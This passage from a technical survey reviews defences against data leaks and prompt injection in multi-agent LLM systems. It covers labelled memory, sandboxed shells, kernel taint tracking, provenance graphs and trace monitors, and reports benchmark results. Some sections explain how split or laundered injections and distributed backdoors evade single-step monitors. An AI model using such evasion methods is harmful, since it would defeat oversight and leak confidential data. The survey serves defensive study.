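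| Delta wants to know the size of the next order | Delta's email | Untrusted, only Ana may read it | Untrusted, Ana and Delta may read it |

With a single label, Ana's agents couldn't show Ben an estimate from a file he is allowed to read, and a note about her writing style would count as untrusted.

To produce the separate labels, AgentKernel splits the conversation into segments with known sources and works out which segments support each note. It then searches for the least restrictive label whose sources are enough to support the note. Siddiqui and colleagues use a similar method for a single model call.

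With item labels, the system may miss a source. An attacker might write text that blurs the boundary between two segments, so that a note based partly on Delta's email appears to come only from Ana. A label for the whole session can't fail this way. Zou and colleagues accept the risk and rely on later checks of what the agents do, but they present a design and do not measure how often labels are wrong. A company could use session labels for its most sensitive files and item labels for everything else.

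Correct labels protect shared memory only if the system checks them on every way of reading it. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) tested MemClaw, a commercial memory service that stores each item's author, origin and permitted readers. The service correctly reconstructed the origin of all 50 test items that agents had derived through a chain of four steps. But when an agent requested an item by its ID, the service checked only that the agent belonged to the right customer, not that the agent was allowed to see the item. The operator fixed the fault during the study.

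Margalit and colleagues found another fault that could affect permissions. The service rejects new items that closely resemble old ones, and it sometimes did so before a second program could detect that the new item contradicted the old one. If the memory contains "Delta may see the forecast" and Ana corrects this to "may not", the service could discard the correction as a duplicate.

### Files

An agent that can run shell commands can lose a label in one step, for example by copying the sales file to a new file with a harmless name. *Flowsh* describes a labelled command shell, FLOWSH, that prevents this by storing labels with the files.

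FLOWSH runs each command in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can watch every file the command opens and every network connection the command makes. When the command ends, FLOWSH writes the command's joined label into the file system's record of each file that the command created or changed. The label survives if someone renames the file, and an agent that opens the file later gets the same restrictions. Commands inside the sandbox cannot alter the labels.

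FLOWSH holds a command's file changes in a temporary layer until it has checked them. If any change breaks the policy, a person can accept or discard all the changes together. FLOWSH checks network requests before they leave, because it cannot recall them. This includes requests that only fetch a page, since the page's address can contain private data.

The researchers ran GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office and programming tasks of their own and on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, a command-line benchmark. They compared FLOWSH with an open sandbox that allows everything but asks for approval whenever it can't guarantee that a call is safe.

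| Measure | Own tasks, open sandbox | Own tasks, FLOWSH | Terminal-Bench, open sandbox | Terminal-Bench, FLOWSH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals per completed task | 6.7 | 1.2 | 9.7 | 0.4 |
| Tasks completed, with approvals | 96.1% | 88.2% | 77.5% | 67.8% |
| Tasks completed, with nobody to approve | 94.1% | 58.8% | 77.9% | 61.8% |

FLOWSH cut approvals by a factor of 5.8 on the first set and 22.5 on the second, but task completion fell by 7.9 and 9.7 percentage points. Most of the benefit, however, goes to tasks easier to secure than Ana's. On the researchers' own tasks, the agent completed all 24 runs that did not combine untrusted and confidential data, without needing approval. On the 27 runs that did combine them, as answering Delta does, it completed 21 with approvals, at about 2.5 per completed run, and only 6 without.

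The researchers assumed the worst case for the attacks, in which the attacker controls everything the model writes after it reads the planted text. When nobody was available to approve actions, all 51 attacks succeeded in the open sandbox and none of 40 succeeded against FLOWSH. Eight of the 19 attack scenarios tried to send private data out, and the others tried to overwrite protected files. When approvals were available, the first request in 39 of 45 attacked runs concerned the attack itself. The simulated approver always recognised the attack, so the test does not show how well a person would recognise it.

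The tested policy used robust declassification, so it shares that rule's weakness against an agent's own mistakes.

FLOWSH made tasks take 17% to 34% longer. It ends every process when a command finishes, so an agent cannot leave a server running in the background. It also blocks direct communication between commands and some types of network traffic. These limits prevent some tasks from being completed but don't let data leak, because FLOWSH stops what it can't monitor. Its labels are also coarse. Each file and each network address has only one, so everything from a site like GitHub has the same label regardless of who wrote it.

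### Processes and pipes

*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar et al., 2026) describes Argus, a system that tracks data while programs run. Argus attaches to an agent through the kernel, the core of the operating system, so the agent's code doesn't have to change.

The operator lists the sensitive files, such as passwords and keys. A process that opens one becomes tainted, and the taint then spreads in four ways:

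- to any file that the tainted process opens for writing, and to any process that later reads that file
- through pipes, which feed one program's output into another
- through local sockets, which programs on one computer use to exchange messages
- to every new process that a tainted process starts

If one command reads a password file and a second command uploads a compressed copy, Argus can connect the two. A command's output also returns to the agent through a pipe, so the agent becomes tainted, along with every command it runs for the rest of the session.

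Argus lets a tainted process send data freely to destinations it derives from the user's request. Argus pauses any other transmission while a language model judges whether the task requires it. If the task doesn't, Argus ends the process and lets the agent try another approach.

Kashyap and colleagues tested Argus on 126 attack scenarios, running each five times and counting an attack as successful if it worked once.

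| Agent's model | Attack success without Argus | With Argus | Harmless runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% |

Task success fell by only 0.7 percentage points on average, but many attacks still succeeded, especially those that resembled ordinary work. With GPT-5.1, 80% of the attacks that tried to exfiltrate data through search results still succeeded. The kernel can detect that a program has contacted a search engine, but deciding whether the query belongs to the task requires interpreting its meaning, which Argus leaves to the judging model.

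Ana's email poses a similar problem. Even if the sales file is on the list of sensitive files, at the kernel level the email appears only as a connection to the company's mail server, which looks the same whether the recipient is Ben or Delta. The call to the email tool, one level up, includes the recipient's name, so that is a better place to compare it with the label.

Argus also follows only one agent and everything it starts. It can track data between agents that the orchestrator starts as subprocesses, but if the mail agent runs as a separate service, Argus loses the taint when the draft reaches it. Kashyap and colleagues suggest that several copies of Argus could exchange signed records over A2A, but A2A currently lacks the protections for keys and permissions that this would require.

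### Agents that another company runs

Suppose Delta uses its own agent to handle replies. Ana's company could attach a signed label to its message, and Delta's agent could verify who signed it. But Delta controls the software that would enforce the label, and that software may not recognise a list of readers that names Ana and Ben. The last dependable check is therefore the one Ana's company makes before sending the message. A contract can set out what Delta may do with the data afterwards, but Ana's company cannot enforce it technically.

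| Channel | What carries the label | Where software enforces it | What breaks the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call through MCP | Metadata field | The client, before the tool runs | A client that ignores the field, or a server without labels or a gateway |
| Message between the company's own agents | Signed label and central ledger | The trusted layer, before a critical call | A message that bypasses the layer |
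| Request through A2A | No standard field, so the company must add a signed record | The receiving agent's software | A shared signing key, or an error made before signing |
| Shared memory | A label on each session or item | The memory service, on every way of reading | One unchecked way of reading, or a missed source |
| File | The file system's record of the file | FLOWSH, before it saves changes or sends data | A program outside the sandbox that copies the file or changes its label |
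| Process or pipe | Taint records in the kernel | Argus, before data leaves the computer | A separately started agent, or a destination that hides the real recipient |
| Agent of another organisation | A signed label, if both sides agree on a format | The sender, before release | The recipient's freedom to ignore the label |

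## Rebuilding data flows from logs with provenance graphs

If nobody labelled the data before Ana's agents ran, or if a label was lost along the way, an investigator can still try to trace the text in the email to its source, usually by building a provenance graph from the logs. Security researchers developed these graphs to investigate break-ins on ordinary computers.

### Tracing a break-in

*Backtracking Intrusions* (King and Chen, 2003) introduced BackTracker, a tool that an administrator starts from something suspicious, such as an unfamiliar file. BackTracker searches backwards through a log of system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system, and builds a graph. It adds the program that wrote the file, then the files that program had read and the program that started it, and so on. King and Chen tested it on real attacks against honeypots, computers set up for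 intruders to attack, and each time the graph highlighted how the intruder got in. From there, an investigator can search forwards to find what else the intruder affected.

A log of system calls shows that a program read a file, but not which of the program's later outputs depended on it. A cautious analysis therefore assumes that everything a program writes depends on everything it has read so far. If a mail program has run for a month and opened 3,000 messages, each message it sends appears to depend on all 3,000. Because of this problem, called dependency explosion, tracing an output's origins can take hours and produce a graph too large to interpret. Shared files add to the problem. *Correlating Multi-Session Attacks via Replay* describes a rule that taints any program that reads a file written by a tainted program, and notes that heavily shared files then create false links between sessions.

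### When a node is a language model

A language model creates the same problem as the mail program, since any part of its prompt may influence its output. If the inbox agent opened 40 emails to find Delta's, all 40 become possible sources of the draft. The model may also reword what it reads, so a search for identical text can miss a real source.

The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* separates the edges in such a graph by how they got there.

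| Origin of the edge | Example | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| The software recorded it | The writer agent received the sales file | Reliable if the log is complete and unaltered |
| A person or model inferred it later | The estimate in the draft depends on the sales file | Needs a test, such as repeating the run without the file |
| The agent reported it | The writer agent says that it took the estimate from Delta's email | Weakest, since an agent can name a source it did not use |

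More detailed logging improves only the edges that software can record. It cannot show that the draft would have been different without the sales file. The survey therefore advises companies to log each step rather than every token, and to spend the rest of their budget on making runs replayable.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* that a log may show that an agent deleted a file without showing whether the user wanted this or a poisoned document caused it. Their graph, Agent-BOM, therefore also includes the agents' goals, stated reasoning, memory and messages to one another. An investigator finds the suspicious item, traces it backwards and forwards, and then checks the permissions along the path. Li and colleagues reconstructed four attack scenarios this way, including one that spread between agents. These cases show that the approach can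 work, but they don't provide an error rate, and the reasoning in the graph is only what the agents reported.

### Tracing Ana's email

The main edges in the graph of Ana's run are:

```
Ana's request  ->  orchestrator's instructions  ->  draft
sales file     ->  records agent's message      ->  draft
Delta's email  ->  inbox agent's message        ->  draft
draft          ->  email to Delta
```

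1. The investigator starts with the email to Delta. The log of the tool call shows that its text came from the draft.
2. The writer agent had received the orchestrator's instructions and the messages from the records and inbox agents before it wrote the draft. All three are possible sources.
3. The records agent's message leads back to the sales file, which only Ana and Ben may read.
4. The investigator compares the texts. The figure of 4,100 pumps is in both the file and the draft, which is good evidence that it came from the file. The estimate of 4,500 sets of parts is not in the file, so comparing the texts does not settle where it came from.

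Without the fourth step, the graph shows only that the figure could have reached Delta. It would have the same nodes and edges even if the writer agent had read the file and written only "Thank you, we will answer next week".

Searching forwards from the sales file might also turn up a copy of the draft in a shared folder and a note about the estimate in shared memory, which Ana's company could then delete or restrict.

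### How NeuroTaint tests a path

Cai and colleagues' system, NeuroTaint, automates the comparison. The operator lists which tools are sources and which are sinks. Each tool call becomes a node, and each edge records the type of evidence for the flow and a confidence score. For every call to a sink, NeuroTaint collects the sources with a path to it and compares their text with the call's arguments, starting with the test that needs the least computation.

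| Test | What counts as a match | What it could catch in Ana's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | A random code that NeuroTaint added to the source also appears in the call | A passage copied together with the code |
| Shared wording | The longest sequence in common is at least 15% as long as the shorter text | A sentence taken from the sales file |
| Similar meaning | The texts have a similarity score of at least 0.60 | A paraphrase of a short sales report |
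| Similar passage | One part of the source is similar enough, even if the whole is not | One line about pumps from a long file |

The similarity score compares embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. For text retrieved from memory, the threshold rises to 0.85. The marker test works only if NeuroTaint added the code during the run, so an investigator cannot use it on an old log.

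The source may have influenced the agent's action even if none of these tests finds a match, so NeuroTaint then replaces the source with a neutral line such as "No relevant information found" and prompts a language model to judge whether the agent would still have made the same call. If not, NeuroTaint reports that the source influenced the call. This test could connect the estimate of 4,500 to the sales file, since the writer agent would have had no basis for the number without the file.

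The answer is a model's prediction, which is weaker evidence than running the agent again. NeuroTaint also removes only one source at a time, so it can miss an influence when either of two sources would have been enough. For example, if an old memory note also contained the estimate, removing the sales file would change nothing.

To follow data across sessions, NeuroTaint stores the labels with each memory item and saves the whole graph when a session ends. In one of the paper's examples, an agent stores a confidential revenue forecast on the first day and uses it on the fourth day to write a report. NeuroTaint reloads the graph, restores the forecast's origin when the agent retrieves the forecast, and runs its tests when the agent writes the report. In Ana's company, this could connect next month's letter to Delta with this month's sales file.

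NeuroTaint reports a flow whether or not the recipient may have the data, so somebody would still have to check the list of readers.

### TaintBench and the comparison with FIDES

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on their own benchmark, TaintBench, which has 20 scenarios for each of 20 agent frameworks. Data flows from a source to a sink in 200 of the 400 scenarios. Many of the other 200 also contain both a source and a sink, but no data flows from one to the other. The agents used GPT-4.1 mini, and the researchers ran each scenario five times and took the majority result.

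The main measure is F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

NeuroTaint scored 0.928, while Costa and colleagues' labelling system, FIDES, scored 0.522. The table shows how often each system raised an alarm in the most informative groups of scenarios.

| Scenarios | Number | NeuroTaint alarms | FIDES alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow with nearly the same wording | 30 | 30 | 29 |
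| Flow with rewording over several steps | 42 | 35 | 31 |
| Influence on the action only | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Flow across sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| No flow, though source and sink are both present | 140 | 1 | 94 |
| No flow, but source and sink cover the same topic | 14 | 14 | 9 |

NeuroTaint's biggest advantages are in following data between sessions and ignoring paths that carried nothing. But it raised false alarms in all 14 scenarios with a shared topic. This is a concern for offices, where many documents are about the same customers and products.

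The comparison puts FIDES at a disadvantage because it is designed to prevent flows, not to detect them afterwards. The test used it as a detector that treats a path from a source to a sink as strong evidence of a flow, so the caution behind its guarantee was counted as error. Flagging every scenario would have given a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667, which is better than FIDES did.

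FIDES also raised no alarms on four of the frameworks, which may reflect how the researchers connected it to those frameworks. The four account for 40 of its 92 misses, but excluding them raises its F1 only to 0.578, against 0.927 for NeuroTaint, so they do not explain the gap.

The benchmark also suits NeuroTaint. The researchers fixed the labels before comparing the two systems, but they built several groups of scenarios around the kinds of evidence NeuroTaint looks for. The "safe-control policies" also used a similarity threshold of 0.95 instead of 0.60. This term appears to mean the scenarios without a flow. If so, NeuroTaint was less sensitive in exactly the cases where an alarm would have been wrong. A company could not adjust the threshold this way because it would not know in advance which runs were harmless.

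The systems performed almost equally on two older benchmarks by other researchers. Their F1 scores differed by at most 0.001 on InjecAgent, which tests prompt injection, and both scored 0.760 on a selection of 79 cases from ToolEmu, which simulates risky tools. Those benchmarks label unsafe actions, not data flows, so the results are weak evidence of which system traces data better.

NeuroTaint's recall fell to 0.547 when the agents used Claude Opus 4.6. This is partly because a stronger model may ignore the planted text, and the benchmark counts the scenario as a miss even though no flow occurred. The recall figure therefore reflects both NeuroTaint's errors and cases where the agents ignored the planted text.

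The audit averaged 0.25 seconds per unit of execution, and each query about influence used about 457 tokens. Cai and colleagues also had other models review the 203 scenarios that NeuroTaint flagged and decide which actions were unsafe. Claude Opus 4.6 discarded all 16 false alarms but also 8 of the 187 real flows.

### Recording the source of every argument

*Agent-Sentry* builds its graph while the agent works and uses it to block actions. For every argument of a tool call, the agent must report the value's source and whether it copied, derived or generated the value. Agent-Sentry removes this information before the tool runs. Because each argument, rather than each call, gets its own edge, the graph can show that an email's recipient address came from the user while its text came from a stranger's web page.

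From these edges, Agent-Sentry computes the untrusted hop depth, which measures how many untrusted retrievals in a row led to a value. For an argument whose sources are the set *S*,

depth(*S*) = the largest *h*(*c*) for any *c* in *S*,

where *h*(*c*) is 0 if *c* is not an untrusted retrieval. If it is, *h*(*c*) is 1 plus the greatest depth among the arguments of *c*.

Suppose Delta's email contains a link, an agent opens it, and the reply quotes the page. The page's address came from an untrusted email, so the reply's text has a depth of two. The paper treats a depth of two or more as the sign of a laundered injection, meaning one that passed through more than one untrusted source before it reached the action.

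With several agents, the formula can lose track of untrusted content. If the orchestrator gets the draft by calling the writer agent, and nobody has listed that call as an untrusted retrieval, the depth returns to 0 even if the draft repeats Delta's words. To prevent this, a designer would have to treat the output of every agent that reads outside content as untrusted.

A classifier uses the depth and 16 other features to allow an action, block it or call it ambiguous. Agent-Sentry then allows some ambiguous actions because their values appeared in earlier harmless runs and come from trusted sources. A language model judges the rest. The researchers also tried hand-written rules in place of the classifier and tested both versions on recorded runs.

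| Test runs | Classifier: attacks blocked | Classifier: harmless runs allowed | Rules: attacks blocked | Rules: harmless runs allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks the researchers generated, tested on held-out runs | 96.8% | 96.4% | 95.3% | 89.3% |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn, tested on held-out runs | 91.2% | 69.1% | 93.2% | 87.1% |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn, after fitting only on the generated tasks | 90.9% | 64.4% | 95.0% | 79.1% |
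| AgentDojo and AgentDyn, fitted and tested on the same runs | – | – | 94.3% | 95.1% |

The paper's abstract reports the last row, which overstates how well the system would handle new tasks. The other rows for AgentDojo and AgentDyn are a better guide, although they include only 126 harmless runs. Agent-Sentry has trouble with these benchmarks partly because their users often leave the details to an untrusted document, as in "read the file and pay the bill". A harmless run then has much the same graph as an attack. Ana's request has the same problem because the reply must depend on Delta's email.

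On the generated tasks, the language-model judge alone did about as well as the full system, blocking 95.4% of attacks and allowing 98.0% of harmless runs. With a less carefully written prompt, the judge's figures fell to 75.5% and 82.0%. Adding the graph made the system less dependent on the prompt and cut the average delay from 2.4 seconds per run to 0.07, because only 3.1% of decisions reached the judge.

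Agent-Sentry would probably not stop Ana's accidental leak. In its training data, any run without an injection counts as harmless, and its edges record whether a source is trusted but not who may read it.

### Comparing the run with a clean plan

If a model infers the graph's edges, an attacker may influence the graph too. A planted line could lead the model to infer that Ana asked for the sales figures. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) accept that this can happen in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*. Their system, AuthGraph, compares the graph with another one that the attacker could not reach.

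1. One model reads the whole run, including any planted text, and builds a graph of what the agent did and why.
2. A separate model sees only the user's request and the list of tools. It writes down which tools the agent should call and where each important argument may come from.
3. A checker compares the two. It blocks tools that have no place in the task and checks whether each argument came from a permitted source.

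In the paper's example, a user wants to book a flight and a hotel. An attacker puts a false flight code in a hotel listing, and the agent tries to book that flight. Booking a flight is part of the plan, so a check of the tool's name alone would allow it. But the plan accepts only flight codes from the flight search results, and the false code is not among them, so AuthGraph blocks the booking.

For this last check, AuthGraph searches the original tool results and ignores the origin that the first model recorded for the code. It uses the first graph only for the list of tool calls, which ordinary software could read from the log. The protection therefore comes from the clean plan and the raw log, and the first graph's edges, which may have been manipulated, add little.

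| Benchmark and model | Attack success without AuthGraph | With AuthGraph | Task success without AuthGraph | With AuthGraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 40% | 1% | 79% | 76% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o mini | 17% | 1% | 73% | 69% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 39% | 2% | 53% | 51% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o mini | 52% | 2% | 50% | 37% |

Without the check on the sources of arguments, attack success on AgentDojo with GPT-4o rose from 1% to 18%. AuthGraph made tasks take 1.87 times as long and use about four times as many tokens. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini are old models, and current ones may resist more of these attacks unaided.

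The results leave out some attacks that succeeded. If a user asks the agent to invite whoever is named in a file and an attacker changes the name, the poisoned run uses the same tools and sources as a clean one. Wang and colleagues argue that the user chose to trust the file, and they excluded two such successes from a sample of 60 AgentDyn cases. This is a defensible limit on the method's scope, but the agent would still have invited the attacker. In about 40% of AgentDyn's tasks, the user delegates trust in this way.

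When a task depends on what the agent finds, AuthGraph shows the planner the actual data and lets it extend the plan. The planner can add only tools from a list it made earlier, but an attacker may use the data to influence how the planner uses those tools.

AuthGraph handles only single agents, and even a single agent doing Ana's task could leak the figure. The planner would probably accept the sales file as a source for the reply, because the agent needs the file to estimate the order. When an argument is a summary or a draft, a language model performs the final check. Its instructions let it flag a problem only if it can quote a planted command, so it can't flag an accidental leak, which contains no such command.

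### What the graph leaves out

A provenance graph covers only logged channels. If the writer agent saves the draft in a folder and the mail agent opens it with an unlogged command, the path breaks there, and the investigator may conclude that nothing passed between them. The investigator cannot tell from the log alone how much is missing. *From Agent Traces to Trust* suggests testing the logger on a run for which a separate system has recorded every event. An easier test is to look for the fake data used to check the inventory, because finding it where the graph shows no path proves that an edge is missing. A graph of data passed to tools also misses anything an outsider can learn from a refused action.

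Some edges will be wrong even if the log is complete. NeuroTaint can mistake a shared topic for a flow, and Agent-Sentry depends on what the agent reports, although it searches untrusted text for values that the agent attributes to the user. People can also disagree about the correct graph, such as whether to draw an edge from a price list to the draft when the writer agent had the list in its prompt but did not need it. The survey therefore recommends reporting the accuracy of recorded and inferred edges separately. An investigator should make the same distinction before blaming the records agent for a leak, since the log shows that the agent sent a message but not that the leak would have been avoided without that message.

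Finally, somebody may have changed the log. The survey found no reported protection against later editing in any of the agent-tracing systems it reviewed. A compromised mail agent with access to the log could delete the record of the email, and a company could remove evidence of its own mistake before an outside audit. Signing the graph's nodes, edges and order could expose deletions without revealing the contents of the sales file. But if the company removes private data from the log, an auditor may be unable to check where that data went.

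### When an audit afterwards is enough

An audit after the run is enough when the company can still undo the harm. For example, if the records agent sends the whole sales file to the writer agent but nothing leaves the company, the company can delete the copies and correct the handoff. An audit is also enough when testing a system on fake data before release. After a real leak, the provenance graph can help find other runs that used the same path.

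Auditing the logs afterward comes too late to stop an email to a supplier, a payment or a public post. These actions need a check beforehand, even if a slower audit follows. NeuroTaint's tests are probably fast enough for a company to hold outgoing email briefly while they run, though every false alarm would delay a legitimate email. SafeFlow already holds irreversible actions this way, using a graph that it builds across the agents during the run.

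An audit can have more time to catch a leak when agents store data before using it. In the revenue forecast example, three days passed between the session that saved the note and the session that used it, so a nightly audit could have caught the problem before the report. The operator would have to list memory writes as a sink, because NeuroTaint otherwise reports nothing until a later action uses the note.

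## Judging whole traces by their meaning

A provenance graph can show that the sales figure reached Delta, but not whether that was a problem. Semantic trace classification uses a judge, usually a language model, to decide this.

The judge needs no labels, and it may flag the estimate of 4,500 sets of parts as well as the copied figure of 4,100 pumps. It can also catch misuse of a flow that the labels permit. Suppose Ben is about to leave for a job at Delta and tells his agents to compile every price and customer list he can open into one document for himself. He is allowed to read all of it, so a reader check would pass, but a judge could flag the request as suspicious.

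A judge offers no guarantee, though, and its verdict depends on what it reads. Four common designs differ mainly in this respect.

| Design | What it reads | What it could notice in Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier for each step | One message or tool call | A sales figure in an email to an outside address |
| Judge of the joint trace | All the agents' messages and actions so far | The figure came from an internal file, and Ana asked only for a reply |
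| Monitor that keeps state across contexts | Related parts of many conversations | Delta has asked several employees for similar figures |
| Anomaly detector on the message graph | The agents' messages and who sent them to whom | One agent's messages are unlike the others' |

Many monitors judge one step at a time but also read some of the earlier steps. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes one, AlignmentCheck, in which a language model reads the original request and the earlier actions, then decides whether the newest action serves a goal that did not come from the user. It flags the whole run if it flags any step. AlignmentCheck does not read what the tools return, so a line planted in Delta's email cannot reach it directly. But it cannot read the sales file either, so it would have to guess where the 4,100 in the draft came from.

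### The limit on a detector that sees one step

Some steps are hard to judge for a reason that no better model would remove. Hu and Wang (2026), in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, prove a limit for any detector that sees only one fragment, such as a single agent's message. Let *P* be the distribution of fragments in harmless runs and *Q* their distribution in attacked runs. The total variation distance, TV(*P*, *Q*), is the largest difference between the probabilities that *P* and *Q* give to the same set of fragments. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The limit is

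true-positive rate − false-positive rate ≤ TV(*P*, *Q*).

The detector's true-positive rate, or recall on attack fragments, is the probability under *Q* of the set of fragments it flags. Its false-positive rate is the probability of the same set under *P*. The distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that *P* and *Q* give to any one set, so the two rates cannot differ by more than that. The limit also applies to a detector that decides partly at random, because it is a mixture of deterministic detectors. If the distance is 0.03 and a company accepts false alarms on 1% of harmless fragments, no detector of this kind can catch more than 4% of the attack fragments.

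An example with two coins shows how a wider view can help. In harmless runs, two agents each toss a fair coin independently. In attacked runs, each coin is still fair, but the two always match. Either coin alone comes up heads half the time in both kinds of run, so the distance between harmless and attacked runs is zero for that coin, and a detector that watches only one does no better than chance. A detector that watches both coins and flags matches has a true-positive rate of 100% and a false-positive rate of 50%, because the coins match by chance in half of harmless runs. If it checks ten pairs and flags only when all ten match, its false-positive rate falls to 1 in 1,024.

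Ana's case is similar. Agents read sales files and answer suppliers every day, and only the combination is a problem. Under the limit, a detector with the wider view could find the link, but it is not guaranteed to.

Checking every step does not get around the limit, because the false alarms add up. If a monitor flags a run whenever it flags any of the *K* steps, each step has a false-positive rate of *α*, and the errors are independent, the share of clean runs that it flags is

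1 − (1 − *α*)^*K*.

If a clean run has 12 steps, each with a 1% false positive rate, and errors are independent, the chance that the run is flagged is 1 − 0.99¹², or 11.4%. A company with 1,000 clean runs a day would get about 114 false alarms. Errors within one run are probably related, since the same customer's name might trigger the detector at every step, and this would usually lower the chance of a false alarm. That chance can never exceed 12%, the sum of the rates for the steps. If the steps of an attacked run look exactly like harmless ones, the monitor's recall cannot exceed 12% either.

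If errors are independent, the monitor would need a false-positive rate of about 0.08% per step to flag only 1% of clean runs, and such a strict threshold would miss more attacks. *E-valuator* (2025) instead uses a sequential statistical test that scores each action while controlling the false-alarm rate for the whole run. It is designed to predict which tasks will fail, not to find leaks.

### When every part looks harmless

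Hu and Wang also tested the limit in practice. The harm in their main tests was a program, split across three agents' messages, that sends credentials to an outsider. The tests therefore involve exfiltration, though the agents passed along code rather than private data. Hu and Wang could vary how much of the harm was visible in any one part.

Splitting the attack did not by itself defeat the detectors. A trained prompt-injection detector that comes with AgentDojo still had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.84 when the parts contained suspicious traces. This fell to about 0.50, the same as guessing, when each part looked like ordinary tool output. Joining the parts into one long text did not help, but a detector that scored whether the parts fitted together into a single object reached an AUROC of 1.00.

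The researchers then ran the attack on four open models. Without a defence, it succeeded in 58% to 100% of runs, and monitors that checked one part at a time did not lower these rates. For one model, they also compared several monitors with wider views, each set to flag about 5% of harmless runs.

| What the monitor used | Attacks blocked, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| One part at a time | 0 |
| All the parts, as the agents had exchanged them | 0 |
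| A language model's guesses at what the parts formed | 6 |
| The whole run, read by AgentDojo's detector | 10 |
| The assembled program in readable form | 50 |

The last monitor had information that made the program readable. A company would not have that information, and Hu and Wang present this monitor as an upper limit, not a usable defence. The language model in the third row flagged 76% of the attacked runs, but also 34% of the harmless ones, and it rarely identified what the parts formed together. A monitor therefore needs to see the activity in a form that makes the harm recognisable, and more text does not necessarily provide that.

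A simple taint check also failed when the attack left no visible path from source to sink. Labels that pass from every input to everything a model writes should be more robust, because they do not depend on recognising the content.

One detector, trained only on harmless runs, looked for signs of assembled code. It had an average AUROC of 0.874, but at a false-positive rate of 5% it caught only a quarter of the attacks. When the harmless runs included real programming work, its AUROC fell to 0.09 because it usually ranked the harmless code as more suspicious than the attack. It also did worse than chance on a harmful instruction in ordinary language, so it would be little use for Ana's leak, which is a sentence in a polite letter.

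Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, asked how soon a monitor can notice such an attack. They recorded 2,082 runs, of which 428 contained a successful attack, but did not test exfiltration specifically. Answering "safe" every time would have been right for 79.4% of the runs. None of the three general-purpose judges did as well:

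- Qwen2.5 7B, a small language model, caught only 1.2% of the successful attacks.
- Llama 3.2 3B caught 56.3% but was right about only 40.3% of all runs.
- AgentDoG, a model trained to judge agents' behavior, flagged 91.8% of all runs and was right about 25.9%.

A detector trained on this kind of attack, which read the whole run so far, did much better. It caught 99.5% of the successful attacks, usually with twelve steps left in the run, and flagged about 1% of the runs with nothing planted. But it relied mostly on surface features of the planted text, and a detector that read only the latest tool result did about as well. After the researchers removed the most obvious clues, the first detector caught 44.4% of the attacks and the second caught 30.4%.

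A threshold may also fail in a new setting. When Fernandez Arias and colleagues trained a similar detector in one tool environment and tested it in another, its F1 fell from 0.886 to zero, although its AUROC was still 0.864. The detector still tended to rank attacked runs above harmless ones, but the threshold no longer separated them. A company that buys a trained monitor should therefore reset the threshold using its own runs.

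Benchmarks can also measure the wrong skill. R-Judge is a collection of agent runs labelled safe or unsafe. Hu and Wang found that a classifier given only the length of each run had an AUROC of 0.940 on R-Judge, nearly as high as one that read the content.

### Rating the agent's actions

A judge that sees the whole trace can still rate the wrong thing. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested this in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* on about 6,200 simulated conversations between a user, one agent and its tools. In some, the user split a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests. In others, a tool result contained a planted instruction, taken from AgentDojo. The table shows results for judges running on Gemma 4 26B, an open model. A flag counts as in time if it comes after the agent first commits to something harmful and no later than the action that completes the harm.

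| What the judge reads | What it rates | AUROC, split requests | AUROC, injection | In time, split requests | In time, injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current message | The agent's action | 0.90 | 0.92 | 33% | 62% |
| Whole run so far | The intent of the tasks together | 0.96 | 0.52 | 17% | No usable threshold |
| Whole run so far | The agent's current action | 0.95 | 0.99 | 43% | 95% |

The judge in the second row could hardly distinguish successful injections from failed ones. In the harmless runs, the agent read the same planted instruction but ignored it, so a judge that rates everything in the conversation finds much the same harmful content in successful and failed runs. Rating the agent's action instead solved this. With that change, reading the whole run gave better results than reading one message on both kinds of attack.

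The shares of timely flags are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the thresholds on the test runs, with false positives capped at 10%. Most of the badly timed flags on split requests came too early, often at preparatory steps that did no direct harm. With most models, the judges that rated actions also flagged 28% to 48% of the runs in which the agent declined a harmful request at the first opportunity.

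Some of AgentDojo's injections try to send data out, but Pramod and colleagues report no separate result for exfiltration. They also tested only single agents.

### Auditing selected actions

Having a language model read the trace before every action is slow and expensive. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026) use simple rules to choose which actions need this check.

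1. The system records the agents' actions, their stated reasoning and the data they exchange, in a log that the agents cannot change.
2. Before each action, the rules check the action and the events leading up to it. One kind of rule looks for a sequence, such as an agent reading sensitive data and then sending something out.
3. If a rule applies, a language model reads the task and the agent's recent records, and rates the action as benign, suspicious or malicious.
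4. One malicious rating or three suspicious ones flag the run. The system then blocks the action and stops the agent.

Another language model improves the rules and the judge's instructions by studying past mistakes. It keeps a change only if the change raises

recall − false-positive rate − 0.1 × *C*/*C*₀,

where *C* is the number of tokens the audits use per run and *C*₀ is the number before any changes. The researchers tested the result on 149 recorded runs from OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of simulated office work, 81 of them unsafe.

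| Method | Recall | False-positive rate | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
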